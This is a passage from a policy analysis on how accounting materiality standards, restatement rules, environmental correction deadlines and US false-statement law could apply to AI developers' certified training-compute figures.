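Of the nine factors, companies most often left out whether the item could be measured precisely. This factor was missing from 33 of the 41 replies that discussed only some of the nine. Companies also admitted that it counted against them more often than any other factor, in 38 of the 108 cases.

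The SEC challenged 17 of the 108 explanations, or about 16 per cent. In ten cases it only asked for more detail. In the other seven it disagreed, but it later accepted the company's view in four of them and never replied to the company's defence in a fifth. In the last two, it asked the companies to warn investors publicly not to rely on their old accounts. One did so, and the other refused and faced no further action.

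This is weak evidence of widespread dishonesty. The SEC tends to ask about larger and more complicated errors, so the sample is not typical. Acito and colleagues found no sign that companies hid their worst periods. The SEC may also have had good reasons to be lenient. It may have agreed with the companies, or wanted to avoid many minor restatements that would confuse investors.

Other evidence suggests that companies tend to leave errors alone. Ho reports a study by Preeti Choudhary, an accounting professor, of about 2,500 audits from 2004 to 2015. In 41 per cent of the audits, the company corrected none of the errors that the auditor had found, and in only 10 per cent did it correct them all. In another 18 per cent there were no errors. The uncorrected errors tended to persist. Another speaker at the same meeting, the former SEC commissioner Joseph Grundfest, gave the example of Wells Fargo,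 a large US bank whose employees opened fake accounts for customers. A few thousand such accounts could look immaterial beside millions of real ones, so people saw no need to tell the board.

*Restatements* (2022) quotes the SEC's Munter as saying that some companies' analyses "appear to be biased" towards finding errors immaterial. Munter also noted that the less conspicuous form of restatement, for errors that companies consider immaterial to their past accounts, rose from about 35 per cent of all restatements in 2005 to nearly 76 per cent in 2020. Companies may have become better at avoiding serious errors, or more willing to call errors minor. *SEC creates accounting unit in Enforcement* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the SEC created an enforcement unit for accounting and financial reporting in August 2026. It is too early to know whether companies will judge their own errors more strictly.

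Self-assessed materiality would probably work worse for compute than for accounts. A listed company's outside auditor has to agree with its judgement, while most AI developers have nobody in that role for their compute figures. An error near a limit could also prevent a developer from launching a model, which gives it a strong reason to decide that the error doesn't matter.

The regulator should at least choose the benchmark, because a developer would have reason to choose the one that makes its errors look smallest. Companies used many different benchmarks in their letters to the SEC. For the median company, 5 per cent of earnings was $3 million and 5 per cent of assets was $84 million. In the example of the quarterly updates, each omission was half of the quarter's compute but about 3 per cent of the model's total. If the company used 10^26 FLOP a year across all its projects, each omission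 was 0.3 per cent of that.

Developers should also have to send the regulator their list of uncorrected errors. The SEC asked about only 4 per cent of the corrections in the study, and those were errors that companies had disclosed. If a developer can withhold any error it considers immaterial, the regulator cannot check that judgement.

### A number or a judgement

With a fixed percentage, an officer can apply the test before signing, two developers with the same error get the same treatment, and a small regulator doesn't need to argue about each case. Six of the eight largest audit firms use 5 per cent of pre-tax income as a standard level in their manuals, according to research cited by Acito and colleagues. The manuals limit the errors an auditor finds to between 50 and 90 per cent of that level, to leave room for errors that nobody has found. A compute rule should also set the limit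 for known errors below its full tolerance, since a developer can list only the mistakes it knows about.

The main drawback of a fixed percentage is that it ignores context. A 5 per cent line would excuse a small error that hides a breach, and would catch a 6 per cent error in a small model that no law covers. In *Basic*, the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that such lines are easier to follow, but held that a rule that always decides materiality by a single fact will cover too much or too little. US accounting standard-setters have also refused to adopt a general formula. The SEC still seems to prefer judgement. *US SEC proposes overhaul of executive pay disclosure rules* (Umesh, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency proposed moving its rules on executive pay towards a "principles-based" model focused on materiality.

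Judgement can take account of context, but it is slower and less predictable. As the letters to the SEC show, it can also favour whoever makes the first decision. It is awkward for an officer who could go to prison over a false certificate, because reasonable people may disagree about whether an error was material.

The choice is easier for compute than for accounts, because the law has already decided which numbers matter. An officer can find out whether an error hides a crossed limit by adding it back and looking at the total. A compute rule could therefore treat three kinds of error as material without further argument:

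- an error whose correction moves the model across a limit
- known errors that together exceed a set percentage of the corrected figure
- a deliberate error of any size

The regulator could judge the remaining errors from the developer's list, using factors such as trends and the stage of training. The EU's emissions rules already combine percentages with judgement.

The first item on that list gives an odd result very close to a limit. Suppose a developer declares 9.99 × 10^24 FLOP and then finds another 2 × 10^22. The corrected figure of 1.001 × 10^25 is over the EU limit, so the 0.2 per cent error is material. But if the uncertainty is 3.2 per cent, the correction raises the chance that the true figure is over the limit only from about 49 to 51 per cent, so by the reasoning in *Basic* the regulator has learned almost nothing.

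The oddity comes from the limit, though, not the materiality test. With simple acceptance, the corrected figure changes which duties apply, so the error must count as material. With a guard band, both figures would have been too close to the limit to pass. A developer can also avoid the problem by staying further below the limit or accepting the duties that apply above it.

### Who replaces the reasonable investor

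The investor test always refers to a decision, which was how to vote in the TSC case and whether to trade in *Basic*. A rule for compute would need to name both the reader and the reader's decisions. For a regulator, these might include whether a model needs a notification or a licence, whether to inspect the developer, and whether to halt a training run. An error would be material if there were a substantial likelihood that the correct figure would have been significant in one of those decisions.

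A regulator depends less on the certificate than an investor does, because it can demand the underlying logs. It may also use the figures to make policy, for example in California's yearly review of its definition of a frontier model. If a bug in widely used software made ten developers' figures 4 per cent too low, each might correctly call its own error immaterial, but the regulator would get a distorted picture of the whole industry. The investor test can't easily deal with this because it covers one company at a time. A compute rule could require developers to report any error that other companies are likely to share.

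A treaty partner is in a harder position because it may not be able to see the logs and may suspect that small errors are part of a plan to cheat. It also has to worry about figures that are too high. A regulator might welcome an overstatement as caution, but a company can overstate the compute for a declared run to hide chip-hours it used on an undeclared one.

The Supreme Court's distinction between "would" and "might" could be useful here. A suspicious government might consider almost any discrepancy important. Under the looser "might" test, it could demand explanations for all of them, perhaps partly to learn how the other side trains its models. Under the stricter test, it would have to show why a discrepancy would matter to a reasonable government in its position.

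Someone would also have to decide what would matter to a reasonable government. In the United States, a jury usually decides what would matter to a reasonable investor. Two rival governments have no jury. One side may read ordinary measurement error as a likely violation, as the American accusations over Soviet nuclear tests showed. The two governments could set up a joint commission to settle such disputes, or agree in advance on a list of errors that always count as material.

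Under a treaty, each government would have to answer for its own developers' figures as well as read the other side's, which gives it a reason to agree on a moderate standard. A government that insisted on an explanation for every 0.1 per cent discrepancy would have to explain equally small discrepancies in its own side's figures. Investors only read company accounts, so a stricter standard puts little direct burden on them.

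## Correcting a figure: restatements and deadlines

A developer that finds a mistake in a declared figure has to decide whether to correct the old certificate or only the next one, and how soon to tell the regulator. Accounting rules cover the kinds of correction in detail, but US environmental rules are a better guide to the deadlines.

### A changed estimate or an error

US accounting rules treat a revised number differently depending on why it changed. The accounting firm BDO's guide *Accounting Changes and Error Corrections* (2024) explains the standard, ASC 250. A company changes an *estimate* when it gets new information, and it uses the new number from then on without revising its old accounts. An *error* comes from a mathematical mistake, a misapplied accounting rule, or "oversight or misuse of facts that existed at the time". The company normally has to correct an error in its old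 accounts too, unless the error is trivial.

BDO's example is the amount a company sets aside for customers who won't pay. Raising that amount because of new unemployment figures is a change in estimate, but raising it because someone accidentally left data out of the original calculation is the correction of an error. Using old data when newer data was available is also an error, even though the amount is an estimate.

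Whether a revised figure reflects a change in estimate or an error depends on when the information became available, not on how uncertain the figure was. The developer that assumed 40 per cent utilization declared 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, but its chips ran at 44 per cent and the true count was 1.05 × 10^25. If it learned this from a calibration test that nobody could have run before the officer signed, it has changed an estimate. If its own logs already showed 44 per cent and nobody looked, it made an error. The officer's personal knowledge doesn't affect this classification, but it affects whether the officer committed a crime.

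ASC 250 also covers a change of *accounting principle*, which is a switch from one acceptable rule to another. The company recalculates its old accounts as if it had always used the new rule, so readers can compare the years. If a listed company makes the switch voluntarily, its auditor must confirm in a letter that the new rule is preferable. Switching from an unacceptable rule to an acceptable one counts as correcting an error.

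Common compute cases would fall into these categories as follows:

| What happened | Category |
|---|---|
| A measured total replaces a forecast made before training | Changed estimate |
| A new kind of test shows that utilization was higher than assumed | Changed estimate |
| Existing logs show that utilization was higher than assumed | Error |
| The developer forgot a fine-tuning phase | Error |
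| Someone used the chip's sparse peak speed instead of its dense one | Error |
| A bug in widely used software miscounted the operations | Error, even if nobody was careless |
| The developer used the Frontier Model Forum's counting rule in an EU certificate | Error |
| The regulator changes the counting rule | Changed principle |
| The developer trains the model further after the certificate | None of these, since the old figure was right for its date |

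The accounting treatment of changed estimates needs adjusting for compute. A company that expected a machine to last ten years and now expects eight can spread the remaining cost over fewer years, and its earlier accounts were reasonable when it wrote them. But the amount of compute used in a finished training run is already fixed. If the new test shows 44 per cent utilization, the model was over the EU limit all along, and applying 44 per cent only to future training would leave the total wrong.

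A compute rule should therefore require a new total for the whole run after either a changed estimate or an error. If the estimate changed, the old certificate would stand as an honest statement of what the developer could have known, but if there was an error, the regulator would mark the certificate as wrong and might impose penalties.

Developers would have a reason to call every correction a changed estimate. To check that claim, a regulator would need to know when the evidence first existed, so developers should date their logs and calibration results and keep them in a form that nobody can edit.

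### When the counting rule changes

If the European Commission decided to count the compute used to train teacher models, the invented project's figure would rise even though nobody had made a mistake. With an itemized report, the developer could recalculate the figure, and the regulator could keep comparing old models with new ones. BDO's guide describes a fallback for cases where the records no longer exist. A company that can't practicably recalculate its old accounts adopts the new principle from the start of a financial year. Similarly, a developer that never logged its discarded rollouts could apply a new rule on rollouts from its next model.

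Recalculating a figure is easier than meeting the duties that come with it, so a developer whose model crosses a limit only because of a new counting rule could get time to prepare, as facilities do under US greenhouse-gas reporting rules. Companies convert other gases into tonnes of carbon dioxide using official factors, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sometimes revises. If a facility has to report only because a factor changed, the federal regulation in eCFR's *What are the general monitoring, reporting, recordkeeping and verification requirements* exempts it from reporting for the year in which the EPA publishes the change.

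The same regulation has a less useful rule for faulty instruments. If a flow meter fails a calibration test, its data count as invalid from the hour of the failure until the meter passes a test. But the meter may have been wrong for months before it failed. A compute rule should require the developer to check the figures back to the last successful test, because a faulty utilization measurement could have affected the entire run.

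### Three ways to correct old accounts

BDO describes three ways to correct an accounting error, depending on how much it matters.

If the error is material to the old accounts, the company has to reissue them in a full, or "Big R", restatement. A company listed in the United States must first warn investors not to rely on the old accounts, by filing a notice under item 4.02 of the SEC's Form 8-K within four business days. It then labels the corrected figures "as restated" and describes the error and its effect on each line. The auditor adds a paragraph about the restatement to its report.

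A **revision**, or "little r" restatement, corrects an error that was immaterial to the old accounts but has built up over several years, so that correcting all of it at once would distort the current year's accounts. The company revises the old figures when it shows them beside the new ones in its next report, and explains the change. It doesn't have to warn investors or amend its old filings.

If an error is clearly immaterial to both the old and the current accounts, the company corrects it in its current figures, usually without mentioning it.

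The four-day notice is the most useful part for compute figures, because it separates the warning from the corrected number. A company may need months to investigate an error and have an auditor check the new accounts, but investors can stop relying on the old ones at once. A developer that found a gap in its rollout logs could warn the regulator before it knew the size of the gap.

The four days for giving notice start when the company or its auditor concludes that the old accounts are unreliable, not when someone first finds the problem. A company that is slow to reach that conclusion can therefore delay the warning without missing the deadline. A compute rule with the same starting point would let a developer investigate for months while a model over the limit stayed in use.

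Companies also have reasons to avoid a full restatement. Munter (2022), in *Assessing Materiality*, listed the consequences that could bias a company's judgement: recovery of executives' pay, damage to its reputation, a lower share price, lawsuits and closer scrutiny. These may partly explain why revisions had grown to about three-quarters of all restatements by 2020, though better accounting may also have contributed, since the total number of restatements fell every year from 2013 to 2020.

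Munter's staff had also rejected several arguments that AI developers would probably make. One was that other companies had made the same error. WilmerHale's *SEC OCA Waves Big Red Flag About “Little R” Restatements* notes that shell companies set up to buy other businesses had recently argued this about their accounting for warrants, which are rights to buy shares. An AI developer could say the same about a bug in shared training software, but a model over the limit is still over it even if other developers made the same mistake. Another rejected argument was that newer accounts had made the old ones irrelevant. A developer might similarly say that an old model's figure stopped mattering once it released a better model, even if people were still using the old one.

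Munter also pointed out that a small error can reveal a serious weakness in a company's controls. If a developer's software failed to log one short fine-tuning run, the missing compute might be only 1 per cent of the total, but the same fault could have left out a much longer run. In its correction, the developer should report both the actual error and the largest error the fault could have caused.

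### Recovering pay without proving fault

A restatement can cost executives money even if they did nothing wrong. Under the SEC's Rule 10D-1, adopted in 2022, stock exchanges must require listed companies to recover bonuses that executives received because of incorrect accounts. If a chief executive received a $1 million bonus for meeting a profit target, and the bonus would have been $600,000 under the restated accounts, the company must recover the other $400,000. The rule covers current and former executive officers and goes back three financial years.

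Full restatements and revisions trigger recovery of executive pay, but an adjustment in the current period doesn't. Executives can therefore keep their bonuses if the company treats an error as trivial or calls the correction a changed estimate. A compute rule with pay recovery would create the same temptation to misclassify corrections, so the regulator should be able to overrule the developer's classification.

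Rule 10D-1 applies to pay based on financial results or the share price, so it doesn't cover compute figures. A similar rule could cover a bonus for releasing a model on time. If the company could release the model only because its declared figure was wrongly below a limit, the executives would return the bonus. Nobody would have to prove what the executives knew, which is often the hardest part of a case. But it seems harsh to take back a bonus because of a bug that no reasonable check would have found. Recovery would be easier to defend if it covered only errors and not changed estimates.

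The SEC proposed changes to its executive pay disclosure rules twice in 2026. Haynes Boone's *SEC Proposes Revisions to Executive Compensation Disclosures* (2026) describes the May proposal. The November proposal would limit the disclosures mainly to the chief executive and the head of finance. According to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), it isn't final and the existing requirements remain in effect. The rules listed for amendment in the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) don't appear to include Rule 10D-1, so the duty to recover pay should remain even if companies disclose less about it.

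### Deadlines in existing rules

Existing deadlines range from a few days to several months, and they start at different points:

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | What is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 8-K, item 4.02 | The company or its auditor concludes that old accounts are unreliable | 4 business days | A public warning |
| EU AI Act | The model meets the limit, or it becomes known that it will | 2 weeks | Notification |
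| EPA audit policy | Anyone at the company has good reason to suspect a violation | 21 days | Written disclosure |
| EPA audit policy | The same | Usually 60 days | Correction of the violation |
| US greenhouse-gas reports | The company discovers a substantive error, or the EPA points one out | 45 days, with extensions | A corrected report |

Greenhouse-gas reports are the closest match for compute figures, because companies calculate the number themselves and an official signs for it. An error in these reports is "substantive" if it affects the reported quantity of emissions or prevents anyone from verifying the data. The definition sets no minimum size, so for compute it would need to be combined with a tolerance. Otherwise, developers would have to file a new certificate for every small refinement.

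If the EPA points out an error, the company has 45 days, including any time spent discussing the problem with the EPA, to correct it or show that it isn't substantive. A company that asks in time gets another 30 days automatically. If it shows that it can't practicably collect and process the data within those 75 days, it can get more time, up to 180 days after the EPA first notified it of the error.

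The duty to correct lasts only as long as the company has to keep its records, which is generally three years, or five for companies that must use the EPA's verification software. A model can stay in use longer than that, so a compute rule should require companies to keep records and correct errors for as long as anyone offers the model.

The greenhouse-gas programme may shrink, because the EPA proposed in September 2025 to permanently end reporting for 46 categories of emitters (EPA, *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025*, 2026). The final rule announced in February 2026 only moved one year's deadline from 31 March to 30 October, and the 45-day correction rule was still in force on 20 July.

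Under its audit policy, the EPA reduces fines for companies that find and report their own violations of environmental law. A company that meets all nine conditions doesn't pay the part of the fine based on how serious the violation was. The EPA cuts that part by 75 per cent if the company meets every condition except finding the problem through a systematic check, such as an audit. The agency can still take back any money the company saved by breaking the rules.

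The time limit starts to run as soon as anyone who works for the company, including an outside agent, has an "objectively reasonable basis" to suspect a violation. A company therefore can't delay the start by keeping the news from its lawyers. But the deadline is easy to miss in a large company, where an engineer may notice a problem weeks before anyone who knows about the policy hears of it.

The EPA's original 1995 policy gave companies only 10 days to report a problem, which the agency extended to 21 days in 2000. According to FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin*, the EPA reported that 53 of the first 274 disclosures (19 per cent) were late. About half of the late companies had met every other condition. The late companies had still found and reported their problems voluntarily, so a very short deadline seems mostly to have penalized slow paperwork. The figures don't count companies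 that missed the deadline and then decided not to report.

The EU AI Act requires notification within two weeks after a model meets the compute limit or "it becomes known that it will be met". This deadline works well for a provider that sees its running total approaching the limit, but badly for one that discovers an old mistake. If a provider finds in June that its model crossed the limit in January, both starting points appear to have passed, so on a literal reading it is already months late. The Commission might be lenient, but the provider can't count on that.

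The notification passages in the European Commission's guidelines cover one kind of correction. A provider can ask the Commission to accept that a model over the limit poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees and the provider later learns that the decision relied on substantially incorrect information, the provider has to notify again, and the Commission can reverse its decision. The guidelines give no number of days for this second notification. The notification passages also set no deadline for correcting a notified figure when the model stays on the same side of the limit.

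### An illustrative scheme for compute

A compute scheme could combine these rules. No law or proposal uses the version below, and its deadlines are judgements based on the precedents.

The clock would start when any employee or agent of the developer had reasonable grounds to think that a declared figure might be materially wrong. The category of the correction would determine whether the old certificate was at fault, and its effect would determine the deadline:

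| Effect of the correction | Warning to the regulator | New certificate |
|---|---|---|
| It puts the model across a limit, or might | 4 business days | 2 weeks |
| It is material but affects no limit | Not needed | 45 days, plus 30 on request |
| It is immaterial | Not needed | Next regular report |

A changed estimate that moved the model across a limit would have the same short deadline as an error, because the regulator needs the information just as soon. If the developer still didn't know the exact count after two weeks, it would certify a range and replace it with the exact count later.

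Suppose an officer has certified the invented project at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. An engineer then finds a batch of rollouts missing from the logs and estimates that they took between 2 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The true total is between 9.9 and 10.3 × 10^24, so the model might be over the EU limit. The developer warns the regulator within four business days. It then reconstructs the batch from backup files, finds that it took 4 × 10^23, and certifies a corrected total of 10.1 × 10^24 by the end of the second week. If the original total had been 5.0 × 10^24, the same omission would be 7 per cent of the corrected figure, but it would not change whether the model was over any limit, and the developer would have 45 days to correct it.

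Forty-five days would be far too long for a run in progress. A run that uses 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP a day would add 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, nearly half the EU limit. Under a ban, even four business days could be too many, so the developer should pause the run as soon as it suspects that the total has reached the limit.

The new certificate would show the old and new figures, the cause of the error, the date when the evidence first existed, and any other models with the same problem. It would also give the date on which the running total actually crossed the limit. The developer's duties would apply from that date, but a developer that met the deadlines wouldn't be fined for the late notification or the wrong figure. It would still have to do any safety work it had missed and give up anything it gained from the delay.

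The protection would have several exclusions, mostly adapted from the audit policy:

- The developer deliberately misstated the figure.
- The regulator had already opened an inquiry into the model or asked for the relevant records.
- The developer had made the same or a closely related error in the past three years.
- The developer had broken an order from the regulator.

Under the EPA's conditions, a company doesn't qualify for protection if it found the violation through monitoring that the law requires. A compute rule shouldn't copy this condition. A good rule would require developers to compare their logs with their cloud bills, which would reveal many errors. If those errors didn't qualify for protection, developers would have a reason to do the comparison badly.

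### Would developers wait to be caught?

A correction window might encourage a developer to keep quiet about an error and report it only when an inspector seemed likely to find it. Whether waiting would work depends mainly on when the window's protection ends.

Suppose a developer understated its compute by honest mistake, saved €40 million by not doing safety work that the law required, and has now found the error. If it keeps quiet and the regulator catches it, it will have to give up the €40 million and pay a fine of €300 million, the EU maximum of 3 per cent of its €10 billion annual turnover.

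Without a correction window, a developer that reports the error is certain to pay €340 million, while one that keeps quiet pays only if the regulator finds out. A developer that considers only the money will therefore never report the error.

If the window stayed open until the developer received the inspector's findings, waiting would be the developer's best choice. The developer would keep the €40 million unless an inquiry started, and could then report the error and return the money without a fine.

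If the protection ends when an inquiry begins, a developer that waits risks losing it. With a 20 per cent chance of being caught, the expected cost of silence is €68 million, more than the €40 million the developer would give up by reporting. With a 10 per cent chance, the expected cost falls to €34 million, which is less than the cost of reporting. Reporting costs the developer less than silence only if the chance of being caught is above about 12 per cent.

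The window therefore makes reporting worthwhile for some developers that would otherwise stay silent, but only if the regulator has a reasonable chance of finding errors itself. This means the window can't replace inspections, and where inspections are rare, a larger fine or rewards for whistleblowers would have to provide the missing incentive to report.

The EPA's cut-off is stricter than the start of an inquiry. A company must report before the agency or another regulator "would likely have identified" the violation through its own investigation or a tip from someone else. This stops a company from waiting to report until it hears that inspectors are coming. But a developer can't know what the regulator would probably have found, and may stay silent if it isn't sure that reporting will protect it. A fixed cut-off, such as a written request for a model's records, is easier to apply but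 lets developers delay reporting until they expect an inspection. The regulator could limit such delays by not announcing which models it plans to inspect.

A dishonest developer could also lie about when it discovered the error. The "any employee" test makes this harder, because one dated message from an engineer can disprove the developer's account. But the test could discourage engineers from putting their doubts in writing. Requiring them to log every discrepancy, with a penalty for leaving one out, would reduce this problem, though probably not eliminate it.

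Developers could also become careless because they expect to correct mistakes without penalty. The exclusion for repeated errors and the recovery of what the developer gained both limit this. The EPA's two levels of reduction would also help, because a developer whose regular checks found the error could avoid the whole fine, while one that found it by chance would still pay a quarter of it.

A developer that has just missed the deadline also needs a reason to report. If the protection ended entirely on the fifteenth day, an honest developer that was one day late would have no more reason to report than if there had been no window. The protection could instead shrink each week, so that reporting sooner was always better than reporting later.

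## When a wrong figure becomes a crime

A correction window would not protect a developer that deliberately misstated its figure, and the officer who signed the certificate could face prosecution. US law already punishes false corporate certificates and false statements to the government, so it is a useful guide to when a wrong figure would be a crime. Prosecutors generally have to prove that the statement was false, that the falsehood was material, and that the person knew it was false.

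No US federal law sets a compute limit. The examples here use a hypothetical federal law that requires an officer to certify each large model's training compute to a federal agency and sets a limit of 10^26 FLOP, like those in California and New York.

### Two federal offences

Section 906 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act covers the chief executives and heads of finance who certify listed companies' periodic reports. FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* sets out its two tiers of penalties. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code covers false statements to federal agencies, whether or not they are certified.

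| Offence | What the person must have known or intended | Longest prison term | Largest fine for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 906, lower tier | Knew that the report didn't meet the requirements | 10 years | $1 million |
| Section 906, upper tier | The same, and certified it "willfully" | 20 years | $5 million |
| Section 1001 | Knew that the statement was false, and made it willfully | Usually 5 years | $250,000 |

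Both tiers of section 906 require knowledge, so an officer who signs a wrong report by mistake commits neither offence. The upper tier also requires that the officer act "willfully", which in criminal law usually means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. An officer who understated a compute figure but believed that regulators accepted such rounding might fall in the lower tier, while one whose lawyer had warned that it was illegal would fall in the upper. Probably few executives knowingly certify a false report without realizing that this is illegal, and courts have had few chances to explain the difference.

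The criminal penalties apply only to someone who certifies, so an officer who refuses to sign doesn't commit the offence, despite the section's title. A compute law would therefore need a separate penalty for filing nothing. Otherwise, refusing to sign would be the safest choice for an officer who doubts the figure.

Section 1001 would apply to a false compute figure in an ordinary letter to a federal agency. States have similar offences. New York, for example, makes it a crime to file a document with a public office knowing it contains false information. A developer that lied in its New York registration could therefore face criminal charges even though the RAISE Act has only civil penalties.

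### When an estimate is false

Unlike a chip count, which is either right or wrong, an estimate partly states what the person believes. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court considered how such statements can be false. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts with drug companies were legal. The federal government later sued, alleging that some of the drug companies' payments were kickbacks, and investors sued because Omnicare's opinion had been wrong.

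The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But the company could still be liable in three situations, each of which could arise with compute:

- *The speaker doesn't hold the opinion.* An officer certifies an estimate based on 40 per cent utilization but believes that the chips ran at 44.
- *The opinion includes a false fact.* The certificate says that engineers measured utilization during the run, but they copied it from another model.
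- *The opinion lacks the basis that a reader would expect.* The officer gives an estimate without disclosing that nobody looked at the run's logs.

The last situation depends on context. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is legal without having consulted a lawyer. Investors would expect the company to have made some inquiry of that kind, but not to disclose every fact that weighs against its belief. Similarly, an officer wouldn't have to mention one engineer's doubts if the company had investigated them and had good reason to reject them.

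*Omnicare* was a civil case about share offerings, where investors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. It shows how an estimate can mislead but doesn't define a crime. The missing-basis case would be especially hard to prosecute. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a law against false statements to banks doesn't cover statements that are misleading but true. Thompson had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans. When asked to repay the full amount, he said he had borrowed $110,000, the size of the first loan.

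An officer could do the same by reporting that pre-training took 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP and not mentioning reinforcement learning. Section 1001 has a separate clause on concealing material facts, but it generally applies only to someone with a duty to disclose them. This evasion would be much harder if the certificate required the officer to report the total under a named rule and to state that nothing important is missing.

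Forecasts need more protection, because a developer can change its plans for honest reasons. Under an SEC rule reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 230.175*, certain forward-looking statements by companies don't count as fraudulent unless someone shows that the company lacked a reasonable basis for them or didn't make them in good faith. Under a similar rule for compute, if a developer planned a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP and later extended it, its forecast wouldn't count as fraudulent. If its board had already approved a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP when it made the forecast, the forecast would have had no reasonable basis.

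### Could the error influence the agency?

In financial reporting, an error is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor. Under Section 1001, by contrast, a false statement is material if it has a natural tendency to influence the agency's decision, or is capable of influencing it. In the leading case, *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), the Supreme Court held that a jury, not a judge, must decide whether a statement was material. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 911 Materiality* notes that the Court didn't set the definition in that case. Both sides had accepted one from an earlier case about citizenship.

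Suppose a listed company declares 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP for a model that took 1.02 × 10^26, a figure 3 per cent too low. The company's accounts still show the correct amount spent on chips and electricity, so a reasonable investor might not care. But the agency uses the figure to decide whether the model is over the limit, and the error makes a model that is over the limit appear to be under it. The error can therefore be material under section 1001 even if it is immaterial to investors.

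According to the Department of Justice's *Elements Of Perjury*, which uses the same definition, a false statement can be material even if it didn't influence or mislead anyone. An officer therefore couldn't escape liability by showing that the inspector already had the cloud bills and never believed the certificate.

The agency test is usually easier for prosecutors to meet, but not always. In *United States v. Litvak* (2015), a bond trader had lied to investment funds about the prices of securities. The US Treasury had put money into the funds, so prosecutors charged the trader under section 1001. The Second Circuit reversed the section 1001 convictions because the Treasury had no say in which bonds the funds bought, so the lies couldn't have influenced any Treasury decision. The court also held that a jury could find the same lies material to the investors.

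Prosecutors would face a similar problem with an error far from any limit. If a developer declared 5.00 × 10^25 FLOP when the true count was 5.15 × 10^25, prosecutors would have to name a decision that the extra 3 per cent could have affected. They might argue that the agency uses the figures to choose which models to inspect. That argument is more plausible if the agency has published its selection method, such as inspecting every model above half the limit and a sample of the rest.

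Congress could also leave materiality out of the offence. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Wells* (1997) that the law on false statements to banks has no materiality requirement. A compute law written the same way would make a deliberate lie a crime even if it changed the total by only 0.1 per cent. The jury would not have to decide whether the lie could have influenced the agency, but prosecutors would have to decide which trivial lies to prosecute.

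### What the officer knew

An officer who believes a false figure isn't lying. The most difficult cases involve officers who suspected a problem and avoided finding out.

US courts treat deliberate ignorance as equivalent to knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case, the Supreme Court borrowed this idea from criminal law and set out its requirements. The person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The company in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer and hired a lawyer to check whether the design infringed any patents, but didn't tell the lawyer it was a copy.

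An officer would be deliberately ignorant about a compute figure if they had heard that the utilization figure was probably too low and told the engineers not to send the new measurements until after the filing date. An officer who was too busy to read the engineers' report would be careless. One who knew there was a serious risk of error and signed anyway, without taking steps to avoid the truth, would be reckless. The Court distinguished carelessness and recklessness from deliberate ignorance, and neither would normally be enough for criminal liability under section 906.

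A duty to make reasonable inquiries makes such excuses harder to use. If the certificate says that the officer questioned the people who calculated the figure, and the officer never did, that statement is a lie, whatever the officer believed about the compute. Prosecutors could prove it from calendars and messages without establishing how much compute was used. They would still have to show that the lie could have influenced the agency, which seems likely if the agency relies on the inquiry to decide which figures to check.

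Signed statements from subordinates can help either the officer or the prosecution. If the head of infrastructure signs a statement that the chip-hours are complete, the officer has good evidence of having relied on it honestly. But if the statement contains a warning, prosecutors can use it to show exactly when the officer received that warning.

The guilty person may also be someone other than the signer. Under US law, a person who willfully causes someone else to commit a criminal act is punishable as if they had done it themselves, even if the other person is innocent. An engineer who gave the chief executive a false token count for the certificate could be convicted even if the executive believed the count.

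### When the rule is unclear

Counting rules leave some questions open, so an officer accused of lying may say that the figure was correct under another reading of the rules. Whether this defense works depends partly on whether prosecutors are trying to prove that the figure was false or that the officer knew it was false.

The main recent case on knowledge is *SuperValu* (2023), which was also civil. Government health programmes asked pharmacies for their "usual and customary" prices. SuperValu's pharmacies gave many customers discounts but allegedly reported the higher list prices. A lower court ruled for SuperValu because the company's reading of the phrase was objectively reasonable, regardless of what it had believed at the time. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the company's beliefs when it submitted its claims matter under the False Claims Act, which penalizes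 false bills to the government. A company that thought its claims were false can't rely on a better interpretation that its lawyers thought of later.

The Act also covers reckless disregard of the truth, which section 906 does not, so *SuperValu* doesn't apply directly in a criminal case. But it suggests that an officer's emails would matter more than an expert's view of what the rule could have meant.

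The defence is stronger on falsity. In *United States v. Whiteside* (2002), a jury had convicted two hospital executives of making false statements in a claim for Medicare payments. The claim had classified interest on a debt in a way that increased the payments, and the rules were unclear about how to classify it. A federal appeals court threw out the convictions. It held that when a statement's truth depends on how one interprets the law, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that no reasonable interpretation makes it true.

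The two rulings can lead to different results for the same officer. Suppose an officer privately thinks that a rule requires the developer to count abandoned branches, but leaves them out because the wording is vague. That belief would support a civil case under *SuperValu*, but under *Whiteside* the officer might still avoid conviction because the figure was true on another reasonable reading. A regulator that wants prosecutions to succeed has to write a clear counting rule first. It could also offer binding answers to developers' questions, so that officers with doubts can ask and have less excuse for guessing.

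### The HealthSouth verdict

Richard Scrushy, the founder of the rehabilitation hospital chain HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial on a charge of false certification under Sarbanes–Oxley. HealthSouth had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Five of its former heads of finance pleaded guilty and testified that Scrushy knew about the fraud. His lawyers argued that the subordinates had carried it out themselves and were lying to get shorter sentences. In June 2005, the jury acquitted Scrushy on all 36 remaining counts.

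The acquittal shows how hard it can be to prove what a chief executive knew, even when the false numbers aren't in dispute and several insiders are willing to testify. It doesn't show that section 906 is unworkable, since some of the finance chiefs pleaded guilty to false certification and another jury might have believed them about Scrushy. In 2009, an Alabama judge ordered Scrushy to pay almost $2.9 billion in a civil case over the same fraud, where the standard of proof was lower.

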